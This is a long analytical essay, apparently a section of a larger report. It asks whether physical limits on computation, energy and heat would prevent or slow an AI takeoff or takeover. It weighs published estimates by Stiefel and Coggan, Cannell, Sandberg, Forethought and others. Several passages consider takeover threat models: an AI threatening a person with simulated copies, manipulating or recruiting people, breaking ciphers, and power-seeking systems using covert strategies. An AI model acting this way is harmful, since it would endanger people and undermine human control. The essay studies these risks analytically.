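Some models of takeoff do run into the ultimate limits, because they predict infinite computing power in a finite time. In ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time, so computing power is finite at any given time. If AI systems speed up their own improvement, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months, so the model predicts infinite computing power in less than six years.

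Computing power cannot grow without limit. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* rejects its author's earlier expectation that a superintelligence would become infinitely intelligent almost at once, partly because exponential growth in a finite space must level off. How soon it levels off depends on how many doublings it takes to reach the limit and how long each doubling takes.

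The next table starts from the 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s of December 2026. A doubling every two years is the traditional pace of Moore's law. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total capacity of the world's AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022. Nobody has observed monthly doubling, but that column shows what a very fast takeoff would mean.

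| Ceiling | Doublings from today | One a month | One every 7 months | One every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 43 GW | 25 | 2 years | 15 years | 51 years |
| Landauer limit, all sunlight | 47 | 4 years | 28 years | 94 years |
| Margolus–Levitin limit, 1 kg | 80 | 7 years | 47 years | 160 years |
| Roberts's black hole | 99 | 8 years | 58 years | 197 years |

The seven-month pace is unlikely to last for decades. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter now doubles every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Much of this growth comes from buying more chips, and spending on them cannot keep doubling for long once it is a large part of the world economy.

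Efficiency has improved far more slowly than total capacity. Getting from today's computing to the ceiling for all sunlight would take about 22 doublings of power and 25 of FLOP per joule. Dean expects the main Nvidia chips of 2027 and 2028 to be 1.81 times as energy-efficient as those of 2023 and 2024, less than one doubling in four years. At that pace, 25 doublings would take more than a century. The shorter times in the table therefore depend on a different kind of hardware, which AI systems might or might not be able to invent.

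In the 70-month model, computing grows a thousandfold in less than four years and reaches the sunlight ceiling about two weeks before it would become infinite. The ceiling therefore rules out only the model's last two weeks, and anything that AI could do with a thousand or a million times today's computing would have happened by then. Someone who wants to use physics to argue against a takeover would do better to challenge the assumption that each doubling comes faster than the last than to challenge infinite growth.

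### 150 years or 250?

One of the best-known earlier estimates based on counting doublings in this way has been misquoted. Markov cites Lloyd for the claim that fundamental physics would let Moore's law continue for another 150 years, but Lloyd's paper gives 250 years, and the number 150 does not appear in it.

The larger number fits Lloyd's assumptions. He counted forty orders of magnitude between the computers of 2000 and the ultimate laptop, or 133 doublings in performance. He gives the pace of Moore's law as one doubling every two years, so this would take 266 years, close to his rounded figure. Getting there in 150 years would require a doubling every 13 or 14 months.

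A different calculation does give 150 years. A kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10^40 operations per second, thirty orders of magnitude more than a computer from 2000. That is 100 doublings, which would take 150 years at 18 months each. Markov does not explain his number, so the match may be a coincidence. His argument works with either number, because he was comparing it with the 10 to 20 years that the chip industry expected.

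The figure of 600 years comes from *Universal Limits on Computation*, in which Krauss and Starkman calculated how much information any observer could ever process in a universe whose expansion is speeding up. At 18 months per doubling, 600 years allows 400 doublings, or a factor of about 10^120. Their limit is much higher than Lloyd's because it applies to everything a civilisation could gather from the reachable universe, while his applies to one kilogram of matter. Lloyd thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone could extend Moore's law even as far as his limit.

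### Trying every key

Physics also rules out some tasks that a careless writer might have a superintelligent AI perform, such as breaking a good modern cipher by trying every possible key. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 1.2 × 10^77. Even if a computer at room temperature erased only one bit per key, the Landauer limit implies that trying them all would release about 3 × 10^56 joules of heat.

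The Sun will emit about 10^44 joules over its life, so the search would need the output of nearly three trillion Suns. Even if the entire mass of each Sun were converted into energy, the search would need nearly two billion of them. Cooling the computer to the 2.7 kelvin of deep space would cut the energy needed by a factor of only about 110.

The two-minute estimate for a search by an Earth-sized computer at Bremermann's limit doesn't include this heat. A reversible computer could in principle avoid it, so the Landauer argument applies only to machines that erase information as they run, which includes every computer in commercial use.

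The result also depends heavily on key length, because each extra bit doubles the work. Trying every 128-bit key, with one erasure per key at the Landauer limit, would take about 10^18 joules, or about as much energy as the world's AI data centres use in nine months. Real chips are much too inefficient to do this, but the limit alone would not prevent it.

For a quantum computer trying to find a 256-bit key, the obstacle is time more than energy. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about 2^128 steps, but they have to run one after another, so at a billion steps per second the search would take about 10^22 years. Using a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster.

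An attacker can avoid all these requirements by finding a weakness in the cipher. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with a researcher, had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

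An attack that halved the effective key length of a 256-bit cipher would cut the number of tries from 2^256 to 2^128, and the minimum heat from 3 × 10^56 joules to 10^18. No improvement in the efficiency of ordinary chips could reduce the heat as much. A limit on searching is therefore a weak guarantee against an AI whose main strength is finding better methods.

Mathematics doesn't offer a firm guarantee either. The security of much internet commerce rests on the belief that factoring large numbers is hard, but Markov notes that most limits of this kind are unproven. Even the proven ones may matter less than they seem to. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. Markov observes that software developers still settle this question for particular programs when they review each other's code. *What are the limits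 of superintelligence?* makes the same point about self-improvement. An AI improving its own code would need to analyse only the programs it was working on, and it could answer "I don't know" about the rest.

### Simulating everything exactly

Physics can also rule out the claim that an AI could foresee everything by simulating the whole world exactly. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) describes a future in which scientists simulate an entire universe, so that they could "replay the tape" and see what would have happened differently. Simulating a simplified universe may be possible, but an exact copy of ours would not fit in a computer inside it, because the computer could use only some of the 10^90 bits that Lloyd estimated for the whole universe.

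Exact simulation fails at a much smaller scale too, at least on an ordinary computer. A quantum particle with two possible states can be in any mixture of them, so describing a group of such particles takes a separate number for every combination of states. For 300 particles, that is 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the universe. A quantum computer could hold the same state in 300 qubits, but the AI would still have to know the exact starting state, which it could not measure without disturbing it.

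Approximate simulation is easier, but it can still take an enormous amount of computation. A human brain contains about 10^26 atoms. Suppose a computer ignored most quantum effects and updated each atom's position 10^15 times per second, using 1,000 FLOP per update. It would need 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate one brain in real time, which is seven orders of magnitude more than all of Earth's sunlight could support at the Landauer limit. An AI confined to Earth therefore could not run this simulation unless it used reversible computing.

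Hardly any plan would need this much detail. Karnofsky estimates that running a human-level mind would take 10^14 FLOP/s, thirty orders of magnitude less than simulating a brain's atoms. In Roberts's example of exact simulation, an AI threatens a person by running a billion copies of them. If each copy needed only 10^14 FLOP/s, a billion would need 10^23 FLOP/s, less than three times the world's present AI computing capacity. Learning enough about one particular brain to copy it would be harder, and more chips would not provide that information.

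Human manipulators succeed without simulating their victims. A fraudster needs only a rough idea of what the victim wants to hear. An AI that could predict people somewhat better than a fraudster does might be very persuasive, and physical limits on exact prediction would not prevent that.

### What a high ceiling leaves open

The large gaps in the first table show only that two possible obstacles are absent, not that the scenarios are feasible. The AI systems would still need working chips, people or robots to maintain them, and enough time before anyone shut them down. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) lists the physical limits on computing and then suggests that limits on software "may present even bigger obstacles" to AI systems that improve themselves. Its example is checkers, which computers have solved, so more intelligence cannot improve a program that already plays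 perfectly.

However, a perfect draughts program never loses to a human, even though it has reached the limit of the game. If skill at persuasion or strategy has a similar limit, the important question for people is how far above human ability it lies.

Even if physics permits much more powerful computers, engineers or AI systems may not be able to build them. Lloyd warns that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however ingenious the designers are. Markov cites an overly optimistic 2004 roadmap for quantum computing, which forecast machines with 50 digital qubits by 2012. The forecasters had assumed solutions to problems that nobody had yet solved, and had overlooked some important limits.

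Conversely, the existence of ultimate limits doesn't mean that a takeoff must be slow, because those limits are too far away to affect its early stages. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* argues that self-improvement would be "extremely laborious and time consuming", because computing on Earth is finite and someone has to manufacture any more of it. A commenter replied that this showed that there were limits, but not how fast an AI could approach them or how far it could get first. The commenter was right about the ultimate limits, but the manufacturing argument is stronger, because it concerns how quickly factories can produce chips, which already limits every AI company.

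## Does the brain's efficiency show that superhuman AI would need too much energy?

A machine can stay far below the ultimate limits of physics and still need more electricity than anyone can supply. A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, depending on the estimate, and some researchers argue that computers are so much less efficient that no country could power one able to outthink humanity. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) make the fullest case for this view in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They conclude that the thermodynamics of computation makes an AI takeover "highly unlikely anytime soon". They accept that superintelligence is possible in principle but argue that it can't be built with present semiconductor chips.

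### One equation and one simulation

Stiefel and Coggan estimate the power that an artificial superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power a human brain uses, which they take to be 12 watts. f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the AI must beat, and s is the margin by which it must beat them. They set G at eight billion, the world's population, because human achievements come from people working together. They set s at 3, because writers often say that a superintelligence would be to humans what humans are to apes, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

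Stiefel and Coggan put the remaining term, f, at 2.7 × 10^13. They base it on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse's brain in biological detail. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in a circuit of ten million neurons. By their count, a whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons as that circuit, and a human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse brain, so they multiply the power by 10,000 to get 2.7 gigawatts. They also multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran about that many times slower than a real brain, and matching a real brain's speed would take roughly that many times as much hardware.

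The paper divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 9 × 10^8. The correct answer is 2.25 × 10^8, so the paper's figure is four times too high, and the error carries through to both of its final results. The correct value of f is about 6.5 × 10^12.

The table lists the published results, then the results when the assumptions are changed one at a time. The last row is a separate calculation based on Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for a human-level mind and Colossus 2's power draw per chip.

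| | One brain | Three times one brain | Three times all humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.2 × 10^14 W | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| Division corrected | 7.8 × 10^13 W | 2.3 × 10^14 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |
| Also a thousandfold saving from simulating less detail | 7.8 × 10^10 W | 2.3 × 10^11 W | 1.9 × 10^21 W |
| Also a computer as efficient as Frontier | 5 × 10^9 W | 1.6 × 10^10 W | 1.3 × 10^20 W |
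| Karnofsky's estimate, present AI chips | 85 W | 250 W | 2 × 10^12 W |

The published figures for the power an AI would need are about 2 per cent of the Sun's output to beat all humanity, and about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States (1.2 × 10^12 watts in 2022) to beat one person. Correcting a division error lowers the second figure to about 200 times US capacity, which would still be far too much to supply.

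The thousandfold saving matters much more. Stiefel and Coggan suggest that a machine which reproduced what a brain does, without its precise biology, might use a thousand times less energy. They say this would "only reduce, but not solve" the problem, but it lowers even their published figure for beating one brain to 9.7 × 10^11 watts, which is less than American generating capacity. So by their own numbers, their claim that any reasonable assumptions put the energy "orders of magnitude" above a large industrial country's supply holds only if the AI has to beat everyone on Earth at once.

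The choice of computer also inflates f. Blue Brain's machine performed about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. Stiefel and Coggan also describe Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, which performs about 15 times as many FLOP per joule. With both changes, a machine three times as capable as one brain would need 16 gigawatts, less than half the power that the world's AI computing draws now.

### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

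The equation depends on the premise that a machine can match human intelligence only by doing about as much computation as a brain. Stiefel and Coggan compare thinking to pulling a cart, where moving it a given distance takes the same work whether an ox or a car pulls it. They agree that an AI would not have to copy the brain's biology, but argue that it would still need equally complex computation, because a single neuron does far more than the simple artificial neurons in most AI systems. Its branches process signals before combining them, and its chemistry and gene activity affect how it responds. Blue Brain left out many of these processes, so they regard their estimate as a lower bound.

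The comparison with the cart is misleading because physics fixes the work needed to pull a cart against a given amount of friction, but not the number of steps needed to solve a problem. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one by one takes 999 additions, but someone who knows the formula can get the same sum by multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result.

The premise also fits badly with what AI systems can now do. If intelligence required as much computation as simulating a brain, all the world's AI systems together would be less intelligent than a mouse. On the corrected figures, simulating one mouse brain in real time would take 78 gigawatts, nearly twice the roughly 43 gigawatts that all the world's AI computing uses.

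But one of Anthropic's models needed only 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the weakness in HAWK that experts had missed. Even if all that money had gone on electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the average power would have been 17 megawatts, about 14 million times less than the corrected equation requires for beating one human brain. The true figure was probably much lower, because chips account for most of the cost of computing.

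Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this kind of objection. They don't count successes "in limited domains", such as finding a way through a maze or writing text, as evidence that a machine is as intelligent as a human. In their view, it must match the highest human abilities, including acting on its own initiative and adapting to new circumstances. They add that building a footpath takes more computational ability than any AI system had in 2023, because it involves spatial planning and using several tools on different materials.

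Chiel, Coggan and colleagues restate the argument in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026). They acknowledge the "impressive feats" of the best language models but hold that no AI model even attempts the "dynamical thinking" at which people excel. They cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines find chess easy and many everyday human tasks extremely difficult. They also repeat the 2023 result, but describe it as the energy needed for "mimicking the human brain". This claim is more defensible than the original, since a detailed copy of a brain would take a great deal of energy to run. It is also much less relevant to takeover, because an AI could take control without mimicking a brain.

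The defence works only if "intelligence" means the same thing throughout the argument. Stiefel and Coggan dismiss the possibility of a machine that could control people through manipulation, superior planning or force. If a system can plan and persuade well enough to do this, it is dangerous whether or not it meets their definition of intelligence. To rule it out, they would have to show that planning and persuasion need as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. The footpath is a better example, because an AI that could not do manual work would depend on people to maintain its power stations and factories. But that is a reason to doubt the AI's skill with tools, which more electricity would not necessarily improve.

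A brain does learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems use, as Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*. A 20-watt brain uses about 1.9 × 10^10 joules in thirty years. The training runs for the late-2027 model in AI 2027 add up to 4 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take about 4 × 10^16 joules at 10^12 FLOP per joule, or two million times as much. But a company has to train the model only once. Divided among the 600,000 copies in the scenario, the training energy is about 7 × 10^10 joules per copy, three to four times what a brain uses in thirty years.

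### An earlier estimate of ten terawatts

Lawrence Krauss, one of the physicists who calculated the limits of Moore's law, had used a similar argument to explain why he was not worried about AI. He estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than ten terawatts, about half of humanity's energy use, whereas a brain needs ten watts. The gap is a factor of 10^12, or about 40 doublings in efficiency, which he expected to take 120 years at three years per doubling.

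Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future of technology, replied in a blog post, *Energetics of the brain and AI*. He pointed out that the energy efficiency of computers had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would cut Krauss's estimate from 120 years to 63. More importantly, Krauss's energy figure depended on how much computing he thought a brain did. Sandberg wrote that starting with an assumed number of operations and working out the energy "will give you any answer you want." At the average efficiency of computers when he wrote, ten terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second. Most published estimates for the brain were lower, with a median of about 10^18 in one collection.

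In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle tried to estimate the brain's operations from its energy use. A signal in many nerve fibres jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart, and each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules. Ten watts would therefore power 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Merkle's *Brain limits* uses the speed of vision to convert jumps into operations at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Someone can recognise an image in a tenth of a second. In that time a signal travels about 100 millimetres and can pass through at most 100 synapses, which take a millisecond each. That is one synapse per millimetre, or roughly one synaptic operation per jump.

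Present AI chips perform 10^12 FLOP per joule. If each operation counts as one FLOP, Merkle's 2 × 10^15 operations per second would take two kilowatts on these chips, the median estimate of 10^18 would take a megawatt, and the number implied by Krauss would take 400 megawatts. A large company could afford any of these, at least for one mind. These chips are about a thousand times as efficient as the graphics processors Sandberg described, partly because they use less precise numbers.

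Sandberg also thought it was a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. A person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in that time. A computer needs about 10,000 comparisons. Even at ten operations per comparison and 25 billionths of a joule per operation, it would use 0.0025 joules, nearly 30 million times less. A person has to sort using slow, general-purpose thought, although the neurons themselves are much faster. Sorting is an unusually favourable case for the machine, but it shows that no single ratio between the energy use of brains and computers can hold for every task.

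The brain uses much of its energy whatever task it is doing. According to Sandberg, keeping neurons and their support cells electrically charged takes 38 per cent of it, and the spikes that carry signals take only about 13 per cent. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that hard, goal-directed thinking uses only 5 per cent more energy than resting.

### Is the brain a million times worse than physics allows?

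Sandberg's post also contains two estimates of how close the brain comes to the Landauer limit. At body temperature, the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. Sandberg used a lower value, so the figures here correct for this. A 20-watt brain operating at the limit could erase about 8 million bits per second at each synapse. A standard detailed model of a neuron's electrical activity takes 1.2 million FLOP per second. A computer simulating every synapse this way on 20 watts could erase only about seven bits per FLOP, fewer than the ten that Forethought considers close to the minimum. No ordinary computer could therefore run such a detailed simulation on the brain's power supply.

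His other estimate counts only the information that a network of neurons loses as it moves from one state to the next. In one simple model, this is about one bit per spike. A hundred billion neurons, each firing once per second, would lose 10^11 bits per second and would have to give off only 3 × 10^-10 watts of heat. By this measure, the brain's power use is nearly 11 orders of magnitude above the limit. Both estimates use the same physics, but they differ enormously because they count different brain activities as computation.

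Yudkowsky's estimate falls between them. In late 2021, he wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. He was arguing against forecasts of AI based on comparisons with biology, a dispute that *Biological Anchors* recounts. The enzyme that makes the cell's fuel may be close to 100 per cent efficient, but evolution had over 1.5 billion years to perfect it and far less time to perfect general intelligence. He inferred that people could in principle build an AI much more efficient than a brain.

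According to Sandberg's figures, passing one signal across a synapse takes about 100,000 molecules of the cell's fuel, at 10^-19 joules each, or 10^-14 joules in all. This is about three million times the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. If each signal did as much useful work as erasing seven bits, the brain would use about half a million times the minimum energy, which matches Yudkowsky's estimate.

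### Why Cannell thinks the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, who has worked on graphics hardware and machine learning, reached a very different answer in *Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong post. He argued that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size, once you account for reliability, synapses and wiring. He later used this result to argue against Yudkowsky's forecast in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*.

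Cannell argued that the usual Landauer limit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), applies only to a bit too unreliable to be useful. He calculated that random heat would flip the bit almost half the time at that energy, about once in a hundred times at 0.1 electronvolts, and almost never at one electronvolt. Reliable computing would therefore take about 50 times as much energy as the usual limit.

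Besides storing or erasing a bit, a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, and the number of ions that flow through it represents the result. That number varies randomly, typically by about the square root of its average, so telling apart 256 levels (eight-bit precision) takes around 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell estimates 100,000, which matches estimates of how many ions cross at a real synapse. Each ion takes slightly less than 0.1 electronvolts, so one multiplication needs about 10^-15 joules. The brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds, so he arrives at 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second and a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

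For the wiring, he treats a nerve fibre or a metal wire as a chain of sections about a nanometre long, each of which uses up to one electronvolt to pass a bit to the next. Sending one bit one millimetre therefore takes about 10^-13 joules. The brain has about a million kilometres of fibre carrying ten bits per second, so its wiring needs about one watt. The two minimums together are one or two watts, not far below the ten watts he thinks the brain uses.

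Cannell concludes that a sudden AI takeoff is unlikely. He is arguing against the scenario in which a single AI improves itself by many orders of magnitude in hours or days and then kills everyone with microscopic machines. If brains are near the limit, most of the possible improvement will already have happened by the time AI matches them. If brains were six orders of magnitude from the limit, computers could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching the brain, and AI systems might make those improvements much faster. He still expects AI to surpass people, and he warns that power-seeking AI systems might use covert strategies to dominate the world.

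### The replies to Cannell

The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil answered the calculation step by step in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A reliable bit needs a large energy barrier to protect it from random heat, but a device can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so reliability doesn't have to produce 50 times as much heat. A synapse's multiplication can also be done digitally. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers this way means erasing at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of roughly 6,000.

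The table compares these minimums with the 10^-14 joules that a real synaptic signal uses.

| Work done by one synaptic signal | Minimum energy | Brain's use as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10^-21 J | 3 million |
| Digital eight-bit multiplication, erasing 16 bits | 5 × 10^-20 J | 200,000 |
| Analogue eight-bit multiplication with 100,000 ions | 10^-15 J | 10 |

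According to DaemonicSigil, there is no minimum energy needed to move a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and even the energy used to set it moving could be recovered when it stopped.

Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which do not recover the energy they use, and conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. Reversible computers might one day do better, but he thought they were too impractical to matter for an AI running on ordinary chips. One commenter objected that the qualified statement is much weaker than the claim that the brain is near the thermodynamic limit, because it does not rule out an AI that makes progress on unconventional hardware.

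Laboratory evidence supports DaemonicSigil on the physics and Cannell on today's devices. Jun and colleagues achieved complete erasure at close to the Landauer limit, far below 50 times it, but Shimizu and colleagues could not reach the limit with silicon memory cells.

The claim about wires held up less well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, explained in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that wires on chips waste energy because of the transistors at their ends. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, so the wire uses about half a million times as much energy as it needs. Byrnes described several devices that could let wires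 run at a lower voltage, such as tiny voltage converters, but he doubted that they would reach commercial chips soon.

Another commenter, spxtr, gave the counterexample of an ordinary rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long. If one watt is sent into the cable, 0.906 watts turn to heat along the way. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel shows that it can carry at most 160 billion bits per second. Dividing the heat by the bit rate and the length gives about 0.06 × 10^-15 joules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of the 10 × 10^-15 that Cannell allowed for even the most efficient wires. The calculation assumes perfect coding, and nobody could fit such a cable on a chip, but it shows that Cannell's figure cannot be a physical limit on all wires.

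Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was so impressed by Cannell's analysis that he gave a talk on it and announced a prize for checking it (*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*). By the time he announced the winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he had become "much more skeptical" and thought the model of wires as chains of tiny sections was probably invalid. He still agreed with much of what Cannell had written about the trade-offs between size, speed and heat.

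Better physics would not settle whether thinking requires all those multiplications. Yudkowsky asked in the prize discussion why each signal should need thousands of molecules and ions that the cell must later pump back. Cannell answered that artificial neural networks need about eight bits of precision to learn well, so synapses probably do too. But this shows at most that a synapse does its own job efficiently. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* parodied the argument as the question of how much brain it takes to simulate one brain. Another mentioned the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain did not need significantly more energy despite his extraordinary ability. Cannell doubted that von Neumann was orders of magnitude more productive than other people, but even a much smaller difference would mean that two brains can do very different amounts of good thinking on the same power.

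### What if Cannell were right?

Even if no conventional computer could ever be much more efficient than a brain, it would not have to run on 20 watts. The human brain had to fit into a skull, be cooled by blood and run on the food people could find. A data centre has none of these restrictions. One critic of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* wrote that a superintelligence could "make a brain the size of a factory". A commenter on the original post compared birds with planes, which may fly less far on each calorie but carry people and cross the Atlantic sooner.

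By Cannell's own estimate, a population of AIs could run with much less efficiency than the brain. He estimated that about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized AI on a megawatt, or one kilowatt per copy, if people knew how to build the AI. The next table shows how many human-speed minds the 1,246 megawatts at Colossus 2 could power at different levels of efficiency. It assumes the brain uses 20 watts, except in the last row, which uses Stiefel and Coggan's figure of 12 watts.

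| Energy use compared with a brain | Power per mind | Minds that Colossus 2 could power |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 W | 62 million |
| 50 times as much (Cannell's estimate) | 1 kW | 1.2 million |
| 1,000 times as much | 20 kW | 62,000 |
| A billion times as much | 20 GW | none |
| 6.5 × 10^12 times as much (Stiefel and Coggan, corrected) | 78 TW | none |

In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell and a critic agreed that a machine that used a billion times as much energy as a brain would be impractical, but one that used a hundred or a thousand times as much would not. Stiefel and Coggan's argument therefore requires an enormous gap in energy efficiency between computers and brains, and the performance of recent AI systems contradicts this part of their case most directly. If Cannell is right that computers are already within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's efficiency, Stiefel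 and Coggan's conclusion is less likely.

Byrnes considered a human-level AI that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost two dollars an hour, which he noted was well below his local minimum wage. He expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity for them. Cannell agreed that chips were the main bottleneck, but pointed out that energy would eventually limit the number of AIs. Five terawatts, more than he thought the world produced, would run only 250 million of them. That is still nearly as many as the 300 million AI workers in Karnofsky's scenario, and Byrnes thought that even 5,000 might be enough for a takeover. He gave the examples of Hitler and Stalin, who each had only one brain, but they also had millions of followers, so an AI would most need to copy their ability to recruit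 people.

Better software could still reduce the number of steps needed to solve a problem, even if Cannell is right about hardware. Cannell argues separately that the brain's learning methods are also close to the best possible, citing the success of artificial neural networks, which he had predicted. He calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. Yudkowsky's forecast of very rapid improvement depends more on software than on the thermodynamics of neurons, so Cannell's case against it depends mainly on the softer argument.

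Energy efficiency would matter more for robots, as Cannell pointed out, because a mobile robot has to carry its power supply. It could also affect who can run a powerful AI. One commenter on the prize results hoped that if any superhuman AI needed at least ten kilowatts, people could not easily build one in a basement. Another replied that a single rack in a data centre uses roughly ten kilowatts. A limit at that level might hinder a lone hobbyist but would hardly hinder a company.

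Even if the brain were the best computer that physics allowed, an AI might be able to grow brains. Byrnes imagined warehouses of brains larger than any human's, tended by robots and cooled by liquid at one degree Celsius. Stiefel and Coggan suggest that researchers might achieve superintelligence with organic molecules or cultured brain tissue, so their energy argument would not apply to this route. Cannell objected that grown brains would take too long to train, since silicon's great advantage is its speed. The delay would seriously hinder an AI that had to act within months, but would matter much less if the AI could wait for decades.

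## Can limits on energy, heat and signal speed slow a takeoff?

Some people who think AI could take over also think physics would make a takeover take years. One LessWrong user called the Landauer limit a "firebreak" against a fast takeoff. The user started from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to past experiments, that relate a language model's errors to its size and the amount of text it trains on. If an AI can become much more capable only by training with much more computing, it needs much more energy and has to build power stations or gain control of existing ones. The user concluded that it couldn't improve by orders of magnitude in minutes or weeks, but still put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 30 to 60 per cent.

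Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, replied that the conclusion depended on many assumptions, each more doubtful than the Landauer limit. Gwern argued that an AI might gain a great deal by training more efficiently on the machines it already had. Gwern also asked what an AI could do with thirty orders of magnitude of room for growth that it couldn't do with "only" twenty, and why an intelligence explosion that took a week instead of a day shouldn't count as one.

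The Landauer limit adds very little to the firebreak argument. Today's AI data centres give off tens of millions of times the minimum heat set by the limit, so future chips could do far more computing on the same power. In the short run, more computing requires more power because installed chips have a fixed efficiency, and this would be true even without the Landauer limit. The argument depends on the scaling laws and on how slowly people build things. Another commenter pointed out that scaling laws describe one method of training, and that an AI might design a method that follows a better law.

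The user's one sound objection was that Gwern had quoted Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter, which constrains ordinary computers much less tightly than the Landauer limit does. But even the Landauer limit for 43 gigawatts is about 40 million times all of today's AI computing. Gwern's case is also incomplete, because an AI might not be able to use that room for improvement quickly. Judging whether it could requires knowing where the improvements would come from.

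### Forethought's three feedback loops

Forethought tried to answer this question in March 2025, in what it describes as a rough research note. AI systems could speed up their own progress by writing better software, designing better chips, or working with robots to build more chips. Each of these creates a feedback loop, because the improved AI systems can then make further progress. Forethought estimated how much each loop could still increase effective compute.

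| Feedback loop | Room, in orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | 6, of which 2 with present technology | Landauer limit |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | Sunlight reaching Earth |
| Chip production across the solar system | 14 | The Sun's whole output |

Better software alone would allow a trillionfold increase, or 12 orders of magnitude. Better chips would bring the total to about 18 orders of magnitude, and more chips would bring it to 23 on Earth or 32 with all the Sun's energy.

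Forethought reckoned that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Its estimate for chip production on Earth multiplies that growth by the increase in the economy's total energy supply that solar power on Earth could provide, which is about 3,000-fold. Part of the growth in AI's share has already happened. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so 43 gigawatts of AI computing at full power would use 1.2 per cent of it. That share can grow only about 25-fold before it reaches 30 per cent, after which AI companies would need the world to generate much more electricity.

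Only the estimates for chips are based on physics. Software has the most room for growth on Earth, and no known law sets an upper limit on it.

### Where the twelve orders of magnitude come from

To estimate how much software could improve, Forethought starts with the computation a person uses to learn over a lifetime. It puts this at 10^24 FLOP, or about 30 years of a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s. Forethought assumes that OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, based on the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 being as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If the trained model gets as much out of each calculation as a person does, it needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn. Software could therefore improve by at least five orders of magnitude before it matched the brain.

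The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing new. Evolution produced the brain's learning methods through blind search, under biological constraints, and some people learn far better than others. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that better data and algorithms could add another four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of nine to fifteen. Forethought used the midpoint.

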